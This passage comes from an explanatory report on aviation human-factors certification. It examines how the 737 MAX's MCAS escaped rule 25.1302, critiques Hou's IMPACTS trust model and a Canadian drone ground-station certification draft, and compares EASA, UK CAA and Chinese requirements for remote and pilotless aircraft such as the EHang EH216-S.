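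Cessna asked how anyone could demonstrate that a display is "clear and unambiguous", since presumably nobody had thought the controls involved in past accidents unclear when they were certified. EASA answered that this was the reason for a structured method that does not rest on one person's judgement. Such a method helps, but it still tests only the scenarios that somebody has thought of.

Bombardier's comment turned out to be the most relevant to the MAX. It said the rule seemed to reward manufacturers for keeping old systems with poor human factors, because the new process would apply mainly to new features. The French authority wanted the principles to apply whenever a manufacturer modified a cockpit. EASA confirmed that the guidance would require modified aircraft to comply only if the change was significant, such as a comprehensive flight deck upgrade, and noted a recommendation to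 look into the matter further.

#### The rule and the MAX

Rule 25.1302 formally applied to the whole MAX, because the aircraft's official data sheet listed it without the exceptions recorded for about 40 other rules. But JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had applied it only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as something that had to comply, so nobody assessed it against the rule or designed human factors test cases for it. The MAX's alerting system also did not fully meet 25.1322, the current rule on alerts, and JATR argued that 25.1302 could not be fully applicable without 25.1322.

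The rule covers equipment "for use by the flightcrew". Pilots use the trim switches, and MCAS changed what happened after they released them. If that counts as use, MCAS clearly fell under paragraph (c). But Boeing thought of MCAS as a background system that pilots would never use, which may explain how it escaped the rule.

### Was human-centred design insufficient, or missing?

Those on Hou's side of the argument see the accidents as evidence for a new approach. A lecture notice from IEEE SMC cites the accidents in support of the claim that human-centred design is "obviously not sufficient" when control passes from people to increasingly powerful automation.

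The case would show that only if Boeing had applied human-centred design to MCAS and still ended up with the same result. The record suggests that it did not. The ISO process calls for trials with representative users in a realistic context, and for changes to the design when trials go badly. Boeing ran its trials without the alarms, and it did not protect MCAS against a false reading from a single sensor after the ten-second result of 2012. Under Billings's older principles, the pilot should be informed and able to monitor the automation, but Boeing took the description of MCAS out of the manual. Xu similarly attributes the accidents in part to how Boeing put human-centred automation into practice, to poorly integrated alerts, and to training and manuals. Xu's paper belongs to a series promoting user-centred design, so it is no more neutral than Hou, but the review team's findings support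 it on this point.

According to Xu, both Boeing and Airbus profess a human-centred philosophy, and Boeing's version puts particular weight on the pilot's authority over the automation. Boeing still produced MCAS, which gives an authority good reason to ask for test results rather than statements of philosophy. However, this does not show how a full human-centred design process would have performed.

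A better argument for Hou is that more user testing of the same kind would not have corrected Boeing's choice of scenario. If Boeing had given 50 airline crews the same simulated failure as its test pilots, a moving stabiliser and nothing else, most might have coped, and the major classification would have looked stronger. To choose the right scenario, somebody had to start from the faulty sensor and follow its signal through every system that used it, as far as the column, the displays and the trim, and then work out how the pilot's response affected MCAS. Interaction-centred design asks for this kind of model of the whole system. JATR similarly recommended analysing every change at the level of the whole aircraft, with the crew as part of the system.

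Even so, the work did not need a new design paradigm. Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, an industry standard for aircraft development that already calls for analysis of how functions interact and depend on each other. JATR found numerous instances where Boeing fell short of it. The accidents therefore support a narrower claim than Hou's, that testing with users is not enough unless a system analysis has first established what they should be tested on.

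Abbott, the FAA's chief adviser on flight deck human factors, states in the slides *Human Factors and Automation Interaction* that if the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight, the pilot must have the necessary knowledge and skills, and the design must allow the pilot to intervene. The MAX failed the first requirement, and it nearly failed the second for a crew struggling to turn a heavy trim wheel.

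### The 2020 reform and the present guidance

Boeing had broken few rules. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020) recounts that an FAA office reviewed MCAS in early 2019 and concluded in a draft that Boeing had met all the certification requirements, though the draft implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction time were faulty. The draft was still under review when flight 302 crashed, and the FAA never finished it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months "clear evidence" that the regulatory system needed repair. JATR, however, questioned whether the MAX fully met several rules, including those on stalls and the autopilot.

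In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, several provisions of which address failures in the MAX programme. Under the Act, the FAA must require applicants to assess the safety of significant design changes, considering the effects on the whole aeroplane and using realistic pilot response times, and to update the assessments when the design changes again. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can move the flight controls or alter the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA may not delegate its findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the human factors assumptions behind them.

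Under this last provision, a feature counts as critical if its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. But whether a failure is hazardous often depends on the crew's response, and the assumption about that response is what needs validating. An applicant who is optimistic about pilots could therefore still keep a feature below the threshold. JATR had proposed a check that avoids this circularity, in which the FAA would re-examine every major hazard that relies mainly on the crew's action and ask whether it might actually be catastrophic.

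The Act also addressed confusing alarms. It barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying an airliner without an alerting system that separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. Two other versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval when the deadline arrived in December 2022. Congress exempted them but required Boeing to install an improved angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false stall warnings, both on these versions and on MAX aircraft already in service.

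The NTSB's seven recommendations also included tools for validating assumptions about pilots' responses, and diagnostic aids that would direct a crew facing many alerts to the most urgent action. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that such validation tools were lacking.

In August 2024 the FAA amended rule 25.1309 on equipment and systems and replaced the 1988 guidance in force when Boeing assessed MCAS. The new guidance asks applicants to document pilots' response times but sets no general figure to replace the four seconds. JATR had asked the FAA to establish proper times from scientific studies, and to make applicants justify the time they assume for each failure, taking into account all its alerts and realistic conditions. The guidance partly meets the second request. An applicant may still propose four seconds but must now document the figure, so the FAA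 can ask what supports it.

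## A Canadian drone control station designed around the interaction

Hou's interaction-centred design starts from the kind of whole-system analysis that JATR recommended after the 737 MAX accidents. Hou and colleagues at Defence Research and Development Canada, a government research agency, have used this approach to build a decision aid for crews who control drones from the ground. In 2014 a contractor for the agency drafted the human factors part of a certification basis for a drone control station. Hou was also the scientific authority for that contract, so the two projects allow a comparison of what the designers measured with what a certifier would have wanted to know.

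### The five parts of the system

Hou calls the general design an intelligent adaptive system, which has five main parts. A situation assessor tracks the mission, the machine and its surroundings. An operator state monitor estimates how the operator is coping, including their workload. Both send their results to an adaptation engine, which determines whether anything should change. The engine can change the adaptive automation, which does work for the operator, or the adaptive interface, which controls what the operator sees and hears.

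Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021), in *IMPACTS*, explain the difference between the last two parts. Adaptive automation handles background calculations and processes that a crew member would otherwise have to do. The adaptive interface draws attention to information through visual and sound cues, checklists and other means. A designer can therefore help an overloaded operator by taking work away or by presenting the same work more clearly.

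Hou's *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* gives an example of the parts working together. A robot loses its satellite positioning signal, switches to a slower navigation method and arrives late, and its operator begins to lose confidence in it. The adaptation engine combines the outputs of the situation assessor and the state monitor to infer why confidence fell and what would restore it. The robot then uses the interface to apologise for the delay, give the reason, and suggest that the operator control it manually until the signal returns. It also promises to warn the operator earlier next time.

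A team using human-centred design would probably also have included a message about the lost signal. Hou's architecture adds the operator's state as a second input, so the same fault can produce different displays for different people, or for one person at different times. This could help a crew that alternates between boredom and overload, but it also gives a certification authority much more to examine.

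Suppose the engine can choose between four ways of dividing the work and three display layouts. That makes 12 configurations and 132 possible changes between them (12 × 11), any of which could happen while the operator is in the middle of a task. An applicant would have to test these changes or show by analysis that most are impossible or harmless. The operator state monitor could also misclassify concentration as overload. The engine may then take away a task that the operator was handling well, and the safety assessment has to treat that as a separate failure condition.

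### The seven IMPACTS requirements

Hou and colleagues built their decision aid around seven requirements, whose initials spell IMPACTS. They define trust as an attitude towards relying on someone or something to reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. They describe trustworthiness as the perceived capability and integrity of the partner being relied on. All seven requirements apply to the machine, on the theory that meeting them will earn the operator's trust.

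The aid, called the Authority Pathway, tracks the permissions a drone crew needs before it may use a weapon. In a few earlier trials at the agency, crews had lost track of the situation and failed their missions, partly because they had no shared picture of it. The designers analysed the crew's decisions and identified 19 items in the process relevant to the aid. They built five versions of the display. One is a read-only status board for everybody. Three others serve the crew, the crew commander and the outside authority that grants or refuses permission. The fifth lets experimenters record a session and play it back.

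| Requirement | What the machine must do | How the aid met it, according to its designers |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Act in line with the operator's goals and with legal and ethical limits, and make its own purpose known | Shows the current step and the next one |
| Measurability | Behave in ways that people can observe, measure and analyse for patterns | Gives several users overlapping information that they can compare |
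| Performance | Be reliable, valid, dependable and predictable | Behaves consistently and helps stop the crew from acting before permission arrives |
| Adaptivity | Adjust to changes in the operator, the system and the surroundings | Changes its checklists and views to suit the mission and the user's role |
| Communication | Exchange information in both directions, at the right time and in a suitable form | Carries requests to the authority and returns refusals with the faulty items marked |
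| Transparency | Make its actions and reasoning understandable | Shows why a step has stalled and lets users open more detail |
| Security | Stay protected against accidents and attacks | Checks requests against stored rules and explains a refusal |

This is a sensible checklist for designers, and most of it would look familiar to Billings. Hou and colleagues connect the intention requirement with the 737 MAX, as a case of a person and a machine attempting different actions.

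The right-hand column, however, lists features, and a designer can find a feature for almost any heading. The security entry shows this problem most clearly. Hou and colleagues count checking a request against stored rules as protection against deliberate cyber-attacks. The check may catch an honest mistake, but an attacker who can alter the rules will pass it.

The requirements can also conflict. Hou and colleagues cite a 2014 thesis by Tove Helldin, in which people trusted a system more when it showed how accurate and certain its sensor data were, but also had a higher workload and took longer to decide. More transparency could therefore make a handover worse if the operator has only a few seconds. IMPACTS has no rule for settling such conflicts, so a designer would have to do it for each task by measuring both trust and decision time.

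For certification, measurability is probably the most useful of the seven requirements, because an authority cannot check the other six without it. It is also the least settled, since Hou names it in the later paper on trust management but defines only the other six.

### Seven experts at an exercise in Australia

The aid had its main trial in November 2018 at Autonomous Warrior, a three-week military exercise in Australia. Engineers had built it into a larger system, made up of prototypes from four allied countries, that let one operator control several unmanned vehicles. Seven trained military experts took part in the evaluation.

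In the live trials, the experts watched an experienced operator direct a mixture of real and simulated vehicles through three scenarios, and recorded what they noticed. In the synthetic trials, the same experts took turns as the operator, directing simulated vehicles in a single scenario to protect a site from intruders. The evaluators collected data on task performance, workload, situational awareness, usability, trust and teamwork with the automation.

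To measure trust, the evaluators asked each expert to rate the whole system from 1 to 7 on seven qualities: reliability, dependability, predictability, availability, resilience, safety and security. The experts did this after their turn as operator and again at the end. Only security has the same name as an IMPACTS requirement, although reliability, dependability and predictability all fall under performance. The questionnaire had no separate ratings for intention, adaptivity, communication or transparency, so it left most of the model untested.

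Hou and colleagues report favourable comments about the aid but no scores for it. Four of the seven experts named it among the system's three greatest strengths. One called it "the most trustworthy of the whole thing", and others described it as logical, easy to use and good at prompting the operator. Hou and colleagues state that the exercise was too complex to assess each technology separately on the measures, which included trust ratings.

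Experts who know the work can quickly spot a missing step or a confusing label, so their approval suggests that the aid had no glaring faults of that kind. Some of their comments also contain claims that engineers could test directly. One expert said that the aid "doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission", which describes an interlock. A test team could try to defeat it with missing data, late messages and contradictory inputs. Passing those tests would be much stronger evidence that the interlock works than an expert's confidence in it.

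Approval cannot show that the aid made crews safer or faster. Hou and colleagues write that it reduces errors and time taken, but they give no times or error counts and describe no comparison with crews who worked without it. Seven people are also too few to support a claim about rare mistakes. Even if all seven had completed the scenario without error, the true failure rate could have been as high as 35 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A certifier would also ask whether the experts resembled the crews who would use the equipment, as JATR did about the pilots who evaluated the MAX.

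High trust is an ambiguous result, because an operator can trust a machine too much. The evaluators would have learned more by deliberately making the aid wrong, perhaps by freezing its status board or giving it an outdated rule, and measuring how many operators noticed and how quickly. Hou and colleagues describe no such runs. They also report no results for the software meant to monitor the operator's state, the part that most distinguishes their architecture from an ordinary well-designed display.

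In 2021, Hou and colleagues concluded that the exercise had assessed the IMPACTS model only indirectly and that the model still needed direct trials with operators. In the later paper, Hou writes that the exercise "validated" the concept and its seven dimensions, but the evidence supports the 2021 conclusion.

### Comparing the operator's trust with the trust the machine deserves

Hou's trust management system is an attempt to deal with both too much trust and too little. While the operator and machine are working, it compares an estimate of how much the operator trusts the machine with an estimate of how much the operator ought to trust it, which Hou calls the deserved trust.

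The estimate of the operator's trust starts from their general tendency to trust machines, measured before the operation. The system then adjusts this estimate for the situation and for any gap between what the machine was expected to do and what it did. The estimate of deserved trust starts from how trustworthy the machine seems to the operator, with input from the operator state monitor, which the system corrects using the machine's self-assessment. If the comparison of the two estimates falls outside set limits, the system sends the adaptation engine a request to repair the trust.

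Suppose both estimates run from 0 to 10 and the system tolerates a gap of 2. An operator whose trust stands at 9, in a machine that deserves 5, trusts it too much, and the adaptation engine should make the machine's limits more obvious. With the numbers reversed, the operator may be ignoring good advice. (Hou gives no scale or limits, so these figures are only illustrative.)

The idea is attractive, but much depends on how accurately the machine assesses itself. The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* is a favourable case, because the navigation system had the information it needed to lower its own rating when the satellite signal failed. The crew's trust stayed high, and a trust management system could have detected the gap, although a loud and persistent alarm might have worked just as well. MCAS is a much harder case, because a self-assessment based on the same single sensor would have detected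 no fault and given the system a high rating when it deserved no trust.

The two estimates are also not fully independent, because the estimate of deserved trust begins with the user's own perception. An operator who has been lucky with a poor machine may raise both estimates, which would hide the gap between them. An applicant could reduce this problem by basing the estimate of deserved trust on test results and the known reliability of each function in the current conditions.

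Hou's worked example, a late robot, is about restoring trust that the operator has lost. Hou rules out blame and denial on ethical grounds. An authority would also want evidence that each repair moves trust towards the level the machine deserves and does not simply raise it, because a well-phrased apology from an unreliable machine could do harm. Hou's paper contains no such evidence and leaves building and testing a prototype, in simulators and in the field, to future work.

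### The draft certification basis of 2014

The certification work began with the Royal Canadian Air Force's plan to buy a new long-endurance drone. Canadian military rules required an agreed certification basis before the airworthiness authority could clear the aircraft and issue a type certificate. In *UAS GCS Human Systems Integration (HSI) Guidance*, Stewart (2014) proposed the human factors part of that basis for the ground control station. Stewart worked for the contractor, CMC Electronics, and the report carries a notice that the defence department does not necessarily approve its contents. The proposal was a starting point for the department's specialists, who would decide how involved to be in each requirement.

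Stewart took the requirements from the 2009 edition of STANAG 4671, a NATO standardisation agreement on the airworthiness of military drones. It adapts the civil rules for light aeroplanes to fixed-wing drones that weigh between 150 and 20,000 kilograms and regularly fly in airspace shared with other traffic. Stewart found 247 items relevant to human factors. For 173 of them, a human factors specialist would probably need to take part in deciding whether the drone complied. For the other 74, specialists in other fields could decide, with human factors advice if they wanted it.

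Many of the 173 are about labels, colours, lighting and the position of switches. Others specify the exchange of control and information between crew and machine:

| Subject | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Intervention | The crew can step in at any time in flight, apart from listed exceptions such as total loss of the data link or the last part of an automatic landing |
| Control mode | The station shows which mode is active and tells the crew about any abnormal mode, including an automatic switch to another one |
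| Lost link | A distinct sound and a visual signal alert the crew to total loss of the command link |
| Handover between stations | Everyone can tell which station is in control, control is continuous, and the handover creates no unsafe condition |
| Several aircraft | The crew is large enough for all of them, including in emergencies, and cannot easily confuse their data, controls or warnings |
| Workload | A crew of average skill can operate the system with acceptable workload |

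The STANAG 4671 rows on intervention, modes and handover are interaction requirements in Hou's sense, although the standard does not use that label. A military code derived from light-aircraft rules therefore already contained much of what interaction-centred design calls for. However, it mostly states these requirements as results, so an applicant who reads that a handover "must not lead to unsafe conditions" still has to work out what could make one unsafe.

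Stewart's review of earlier research includes a 2006 study of drone accidents by K. W. Williams of the FAA, who found that the crew receiving control did not always know the full state of the aircraft. Williams suggested showing every critical setting during the transfer, or linking the two stations so that the receiving station's settings had to match the sending station's. An authority can test either remedy by setting one control differently at the receiving station, starting a handover and checking whether the mismatch is caught before control passes.

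#### What evidence the applicant would have produced

To help define the evidence, Stewart derived 13 evaluations from the FAA's Technical Standard Orders, which set minimum standards for individual pieces of aircraft equipment. Seven cover the use and legibility of controls and displays. Assessors would confirm, for example, that a crew member can read a screen in all expected lighting, that it does not flicker unacceptably, and that using one control does not block the view of another. Two cover alerts and audible messages. The remaining four cover situational awareness, reach, workload and whether equipment performs its intended function.

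These checks are useful, and a station that failed them would be dangerous however well its designers had modelled the interaction. Stewart mentions that on the Predator drone, the key sequence for the lights was almost the same as the one for cutting off the engine. An evaluation of controls and workload might well catch that.

None of the 13 evaluations covers a handover, because the standards behind them apply to separate instruments and radios. The situation awareness evaluation covers only whether the crew know each control's operating state or mode, or whether it has failed. Stewart also doesn't specify how many crews or scenarios to use, or how many errors are acceptable. An applicant could pass all 13 evaluations and still lack evidence for the handover requirements in STANAG 4671. That evidence would have to come from separate trials with two stations and two crews.

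The aid tested in Australia had the opposite gap, because its designers had analysed who needed which information and permission but produced no measurements that would meet the requirements on workload or error. A complete application would need analysis to identify the transfers and faults that matter, and trials to show how ordinary crews deal with them.

#### Reaction times left to other specialists

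Most of the 74 items in Stewart's second group concern things like drain valves, fuel caps and maintenance access, and it seems reasonable to leave those to other engineers. But four of the 74 depend on how quickly the crew recognise or react to something. An applicant must allow for reaction time when calculating the distance needed to abandon a take-off, and when showing that the drone can recover from flying too fast. Emergency electrical power must cover the time the crew take to recognise that the generators have failed, and a similar allowance applies after an engine failure.

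The size of these allowances matters because a drone moving at 50 metres per second uses another 50 metres of runway for every second before a person or automatic system reacts. The performance engineer doing this calculation needs a realistic figure for the crew's share of the delay, and human factors specialists are most likely to know how to obtain one. On the 737 MAX, Boeing's assessment relied on a reaction time that nobody had properly checked. Stewart's sorting was provisional and allowed for human factors advice on any item, but these four items would have been better placed in the first group.

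### Training, and what the NATO code leaves out

STANAG 4671 does not cover the competence, training or licensing of drone crews, which the certifying authority is expected to deal with through other approvals. According to Stewart, the Canadian forces analyse training needs in the final stages of writing a job specification, which lists the tasks expected of an operator. The team buying the drone need not do the analysis but must supply enough detail to start it. The team may only need to describe what each position demands beyond the training that a person of that occupation, rank and qualification already has.

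This is an efficient way to plan training, but it separates training from the airworthiness evidence. Somebody still has to check that the training covers what crews are assumed to do in the safety assessment. If an applicant takes operator credit for a crew noticing a mismatch during a handover, the task list should include noticing it, and the course should let crews practise with mismatched stations. Boeing handled the MCAS assessment and the pilots' manual separately, which shows what can happen when nobody makes this check.

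Training becomes more important when a government buys a finished product, as Canada was considering. Stewart repeats an earlier Canadian study's conclusion that human factors work cannot shape the design in this case, because the design already exists. The buyer can choose between products and decide on staffing, procedures and training, but mostly depends on the manufacturer to have used interaction-centred design. The buyer should still analyse the interaction, but can correct a badly designed handover only by teaching crews to work around it.

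Two of the code's other exclusions affect Hou's work. The code does not cover the carriage and release of weapons, so the main purpose of the Authority Pathway falls outside it. It also excludes flight that is not determined in advance or in which the crew cannot predict the drone's actions. Automation that adapts to an operator's state could easily fall under that exclusion if it alters the flight path. An adaptive display might not, but its designer would still have to meet the code's requirements for clear information and mode changes.

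### NATO guidance and the "trust certificate"

Hou says the two NATO recommendations draw on interaction-centred design. They have less force than a code such as STANAG 4671. Stewart's references include a 2012 NATO guidebook on fitting people and drone systems together, but the certification requirements in the 2014 draft come from STANAG 4671.

In a 2009 policy statement, which Stewart quotes, EASA said that it might accept STANAG 4671 as the reference code for certifying a civil drone if the applicant requested it. The drone must not need a higher standard of safety than a single-engine light aeroplane, and its safety targets must follow EASA's own policy. To give interaction-centred design similar standing, an authority would have to write the requirements of interaction-centred design into a code or a special condition.

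A proposed "trust certificate" would go further and certify trust itself. None of the 247 items in Stewart's draft mentions trust, and neither Hou and colleagues in 2021 nor Hou in the later paper names an authority that has adopted such a certificate. An authority might hesitate because trust belongs to a particular operator at a particular time and changes with experience, so a certificate issued before service could not guarantee it. An authority could more sensibly certify that a machine is reliable within stated limits and that representative operators can tell when it has exceeded them. That would require an agreed test with a pass mark, which IMPACTS does not yet have.

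### Coactive design

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) approaches the same problem without monitoring the operator. It proposes coactive design, which is organised around how people and machines depend on each other. It criticises the habit of describing automation by its level of autonomy, usually on a ten-step scale derived from work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human.

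Johnson and colleagues point out that autonomy can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, or self-directedness, the freedom to decide what to do. A drone that can fly an entire route but waits for approval before every turn is highly autonomous in the first sense and hardly autonomous in the second, and a single number can't show this difference. The original scale also described one elementary decision, while later designers applied it to whole systems with many people and machines. Railways' Grades of Automation have a similar weakness, since they leave out transitions.

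Johnson and colleagues fill in a table for each step of a task instead of assigning a level. The table records what the human and the computer each do and what each needs from the other. In their example, a person approves an action that a computer has selected. The person needs to see the action, the reasoning behind it and the computer's confidence in it. The computer needs the approval and any limits on how to proceed.

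Some of these needs are hard constraints, which must be met for the work to continue. Others are soft, such as a warning that a task is running late. Johnson and colleagues suggest that support for the soft needs separates great teams from good ones. The table also helps a designer predict the effect of a change. If the computer no longer waits for a request before selecting an action, it becomes more autonomous, but the person no longer sees the other options and loses a chance to direct the choice.

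A certifier using this method would identify what each partner must be able to observe, predict and direct. In a handover between two drone stations, the certifier would check whether the receiving crew can observe the aircraft's mode and settings, predict what it will do if nobody touches the controls, and direct it as soon as the transfer is complete. The certifier would also check whether the machine can detect that the new crew has accepted control and has a safe course of action if they have not. STANAG 4671 covers the crew's side fairly well, through its requirements on mode displays, planned flight paths and intervention. It has much less on the information the machine needs about the crew, beyond safeguards against mistaken commands.

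Hou's operator state monitor is one ambitious way to close that gap. A simpler design would make the receiving crew confirm the critical settings before control passes, which would give the machine the information it needs without any estimate of workload or trust. Johnson and colleagues offer a worked example but no trial, so coactive design has even less experimental support than IMPACTS. Coactive design is easier to certify in one respect, because the designer can turn each entry in the table into a testable requirement before the system enters service. With Hou's full architecture, the authority must also accept a machine that keeps changing how it works with the crew during the flight.

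## Pilotless aircraft supervised from the ground

The Canadian draft covered a military drone flown remotely by a crew. Civil authorities now receive applications for air taxis that carry passengers without a pilot, and for fleets of delivery drones in which one person watches many aircraft. Applicants have to show which parts of a pilot's job are automated and which a person on the ground will still do.

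### What changes when the pilot leaves the aircraft

A pilot in a cockpit feels the aircraft shake, hears an engine change pitch and may smell smoke before any warning appears. A pilot on the ground gets only what the sensors measure, the data link carries and the station displays. The crews in the 737 MAX accidents faced too many cues at once, but they could at least tell from the heavy control column and the turning trim wheel that the stabiliser was moving. The designer of a ground station has to decide which of these cues to replace, and each replacement adds another item to a screen or another sound.

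The data link also adds delay. If the picture takes half a second to reach the ground and the command takes half a second to go back, an aircraft flying at 30 metres per second covers 30 metres before even an instant response takes effect. If the pilot takes four seconds to react, it covers 150 metres. Delay also makes hand-flying harder. A pilot who corrects a drift and sees no result will often correct again, and the two corrections together push the aircraft too far the other way. The usual remedy is to let a computer on the aircraft make the fast corrections while the pilot sends slower commands, such as a new height or a point to fly to, for which a one-second delay matters much less.

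If the link fails completely, nobody on the ground can help, and the aircraft does whatever its designers and operator programmed before take-off. The applicant can therefore take no credit for operator action until the link returns.

Control can also pass from one station to another, which risks mismatched settings, a problem STANAG 4671 addresses for military drones. One person can supervise several aircraft, which no cockpit pilot does. This last change accounts for much of the commercial appeal of moving the pilot to the ground, but it is also the hardest to support with evidence.

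### EASA's special condition for remote pilots

EASA addressed the pilot's side of the problem in *RPAS Human Factors* (2016), a two-page special condition for remotely piloted aircraft systems (RPAS). It applies to drones that carry nobody, need a type certificate (the approval of a design), and could hit the ground with about as much energy as a very light aeroplane.

The applicant must identify everyone on the ground who takes part in the operation, including those who start the engine or handle the landing. For each phase of flight, the applicant must state who is in control and how control is transferred. The control station must suit the crew's foreseeable abilities and limits, and workload must stay acceptable in normal and abnormal situations. Because the pilot lacks the sensory cues of a cockpit, the station must provide adequate information and alerts to replace them.

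EASA then lists what the station must make clear. Several items concern the exchange between pilot and machine:

- feedback after an action by the crew or the automation
- an indication when the system does not accept or follow the pilot's input
- an indication when the system is making prolonged or severe corrections that could endanger the aircraft
- an indication of back-up modes

The design must present warnings and cautions to the pilot in order of urgency, through at least two senses, and must limit false alarms. If a similar list had applied to the 737 MAX, its item on prolonged corrections would have closely matched the behaviour of MCAS.

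The condition contains both design ideas, though it uses neither label. Fitting the station to the crew's limits is human-centred design, and specifying who has control in each phase and how control is transferred is interaction-centred design. EASA must assess the interface as adequate, but the condition specifies no test, number of pilots, or limit on workload or response time, so the applicant and the agency have to settle these for each project. The condition also omits link loss and the supervision of several aircraft, which an applicant would have to address under other parts of the certification basis.

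### The human factors objective for drone operations

Most civil drones never receive a type certificate. For flights that carry more than a minor risk, operators in the European Union and the United Kingdom apply for permission using a shared method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. It rates an operation on a six-step scale, the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), according to the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. The operator must then show that it meets safety objectives, with stronger evidence required at higher levels.

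Objective 20 concerns human factors. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's version, *OSO 20*, requires that the controls and displays not confuse the remote crew, tire them unreasonably or contribute to errors that could affect safety. This requirement is the same from SAIL 2 upwards, but the evidence required for it changes.

| Level | How the applicant evaluates the interface | What the authority does |
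|---|---|---|
| SAIL 2 and 3 | By inspection or analysis | May assess the detailed evidence behind the applicant's declaration |
| SAIL 4 and 5 | By demonstration or simulation, with reasons why any simulated environment is valid | Assesses the evidence |
| SAIL 6 | As above, with appraisals of workload, emergency procedures and likely delays, and an analysis of which alarms come first | Assesses the evidence, may watch the evaluation, and checks compliance in service |

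The scale is broadly sensible, because a survey flight over farmland does not justify the cost of a simulator trial. But the objective requires applicants to examine delays in emergency procedures only at SAIL 6. An operator at SAIL 4 or 5 can show in a simulator that the interface suits the mission without measuring how long the crew take to deal with a failure. Other objectives cover procedures and training, so these delays may still be examined there. After the 737 MAX accidents, though, measuring the crew's response time seems a modest requirement whenever the safety argument depends on it.

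Up to SAIL 4, an operator can submit flight hours instead of an evaluation of the interface. For SAIL 3, the UK CAA gives the example of 3,000 hours flown within the limits of the intended operation, with the same procedures and crew training. If no accident occurs in those hours, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the accident rate is below about one in 1,000 hours. This is useful evidence about routine flying, but an emergency that arises once in 1,000 hours would occur only about three times, so the hours provide little evidence of how well crews handle it.

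### The EHang EH216-S

The EH216-S, made by the Chinese company EHang, is an electric aircraft that takes off vertically and seats two passengers, with no pilot aboard. It weighs less than 650 kilograms at take-off and steers by changing the speed of its rotors. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) accepted the application for a type certificate in January 2021. Because no existing airworthiness code covered a passenger aircraft of this kind, the CAAC wrote special conditions for the whole aircraft, its ground station and its data links, and issued them in February 2022. China published an English text through the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, as *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022).

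#### What the aircraft does and what is left for the crew

The conditions divide the pilot's former work between the aircraft and a remote crew.

| Situation | What the aircraft must do | What the remote crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | Fly the chosen plan autonomously | Choose the route and monitor the flight |
| Failure in the propulsion system | Keep the remaining units working without immediate action by the crew | Monitor the system's status |
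| Loss of the data link | Reconnect automatically and meanwhile fly independently, responding to its own condition | Nothing until the link returns |
| Obstacle, severe weather or another drone nearby | Detect and avoid it without leaving the safe flight envelope | Receive notice of the change of course |
| Manual flight | Keep the crew's commands within the flight envelope | Direct the aircraft |

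The CAAC also requires that nobody should need exceptional skill, alertness or strength to control the aircraft or keep it stable. Certification codes have long used similar wording for aircraft with pilots. The requirement matters more here because the flight control system must work without the data link, so the applicant cannot argue that a good remote pilot would keep an unstable aircraft under control.

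Under these conditions, a manufacturer can claim little credit for quick reactions by the operator. If a rotor fails, the aircraft has to handle the failure before anyone on the ground has read the warning. The CAAC applies the same grades of failure as for large aeroplanes. Boeing justified a milder grade for MCAS by assuming that the crew would react quickly, but EHang could not do this for a propulsion failure.

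The crew still make the slower decisions. They choose the flight plan, and they can talk to the passengers and see into the cabin. They can also fly manually, although the aircraft limits their commands. Passengers may also have to fight a fire, because the cabin must carry fire-fighting equipment that they can easily reach and use. Relying on untrained passengers to do this is also a form of operator credit, and a trial with ordinary passengers would be the obvious way to support it. Under the conditions, EHang and the CAAC are to agree on the means of compliance.

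If the crew switch the aircraft to another station, monitoring, control and recording must continue without a gap, and the stations must have a clear order of priority so that they cannot send conflicting commands. One station may control several aircraft, but its display must then show clearly which one the crew are controlling, and the station must warn of conflicts between flight plans before take-off. Like STANAG 4671, the conditions contain interaction requirements but do not call them that.

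#### What is public about the evidence

EHang put its aircraft through laboratory, ground and flight tests, and AAM International's *EHang Obtains Type Certificate for EH216-S* (2023) lists data links and ground control stations among the subjects. *EHang Announces Progress in EH216-S Type Certification Process*, a company release carried by 50SKYSHADES, also lists "airborne human-computer interaction" among the topics under review. The conformity tests ended in August 2023, according to EHang's timeline, *Airworthiness Certification Process*. None of these accounts gives the results of a trial with remote crews.

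The public record has the least detail on the ground staff. The applicant must set the minimum crew and the minimum number of stations, taking into account the crew's workload in monitoring the aircraft, making decisions, and handling emergencies such as a link fault or the incapacity of a crew member. The conditions themselves specify no minimum numbers, no ratio of staff to aircraft and no training syllabus. EHang's manuals and the operating certificate may well cover these points, but an outsider cannot tell how many aircraft one person may watch, or who takes over if that person falls ill.

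Flights in service provide some further evidence. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (Yan, 2026) reported more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in the city of Hefei, where a joint venture has held an operating certificate since 2025. Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) put the worldwide total at nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries. Even if none of those flights had a serious accident, the true rate of such accidents could still be as high as three in 100,000 flights, at 95 per cent confidence, which is far worse than scheduled airlines achieve. How often ground staff had to intervene, and how quickly they did so, would be more informative about the crew than the number of flights.

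EHang is now offering the aircraft to other countries. Its programme aims to get from evaluation to introduction in as little as four months by having the local authority validate the Chinese certificates, according to *China's EHang Is 'Fast Tracking' Autonomous Air Taxis Globally* (Daleo, 2026). Sri Lanka was the first country to join. In China, the company faces an "indefinite regulatory stall", according to Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay*.

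Another authority can reasonably reuse Chinese tests of the rotors and structure, which will behave the same way in Colombo. It has less reason to reuse the evidence on data links and ground crews. The CAAC requires a back-up data link and, if the operator uses commercial mobile networks, a different provider for each link. Two providers' networks that are independent in one city may not be in another, and the quality of the ground crew also depends on who is hired locally.

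### The US Part 108 rule

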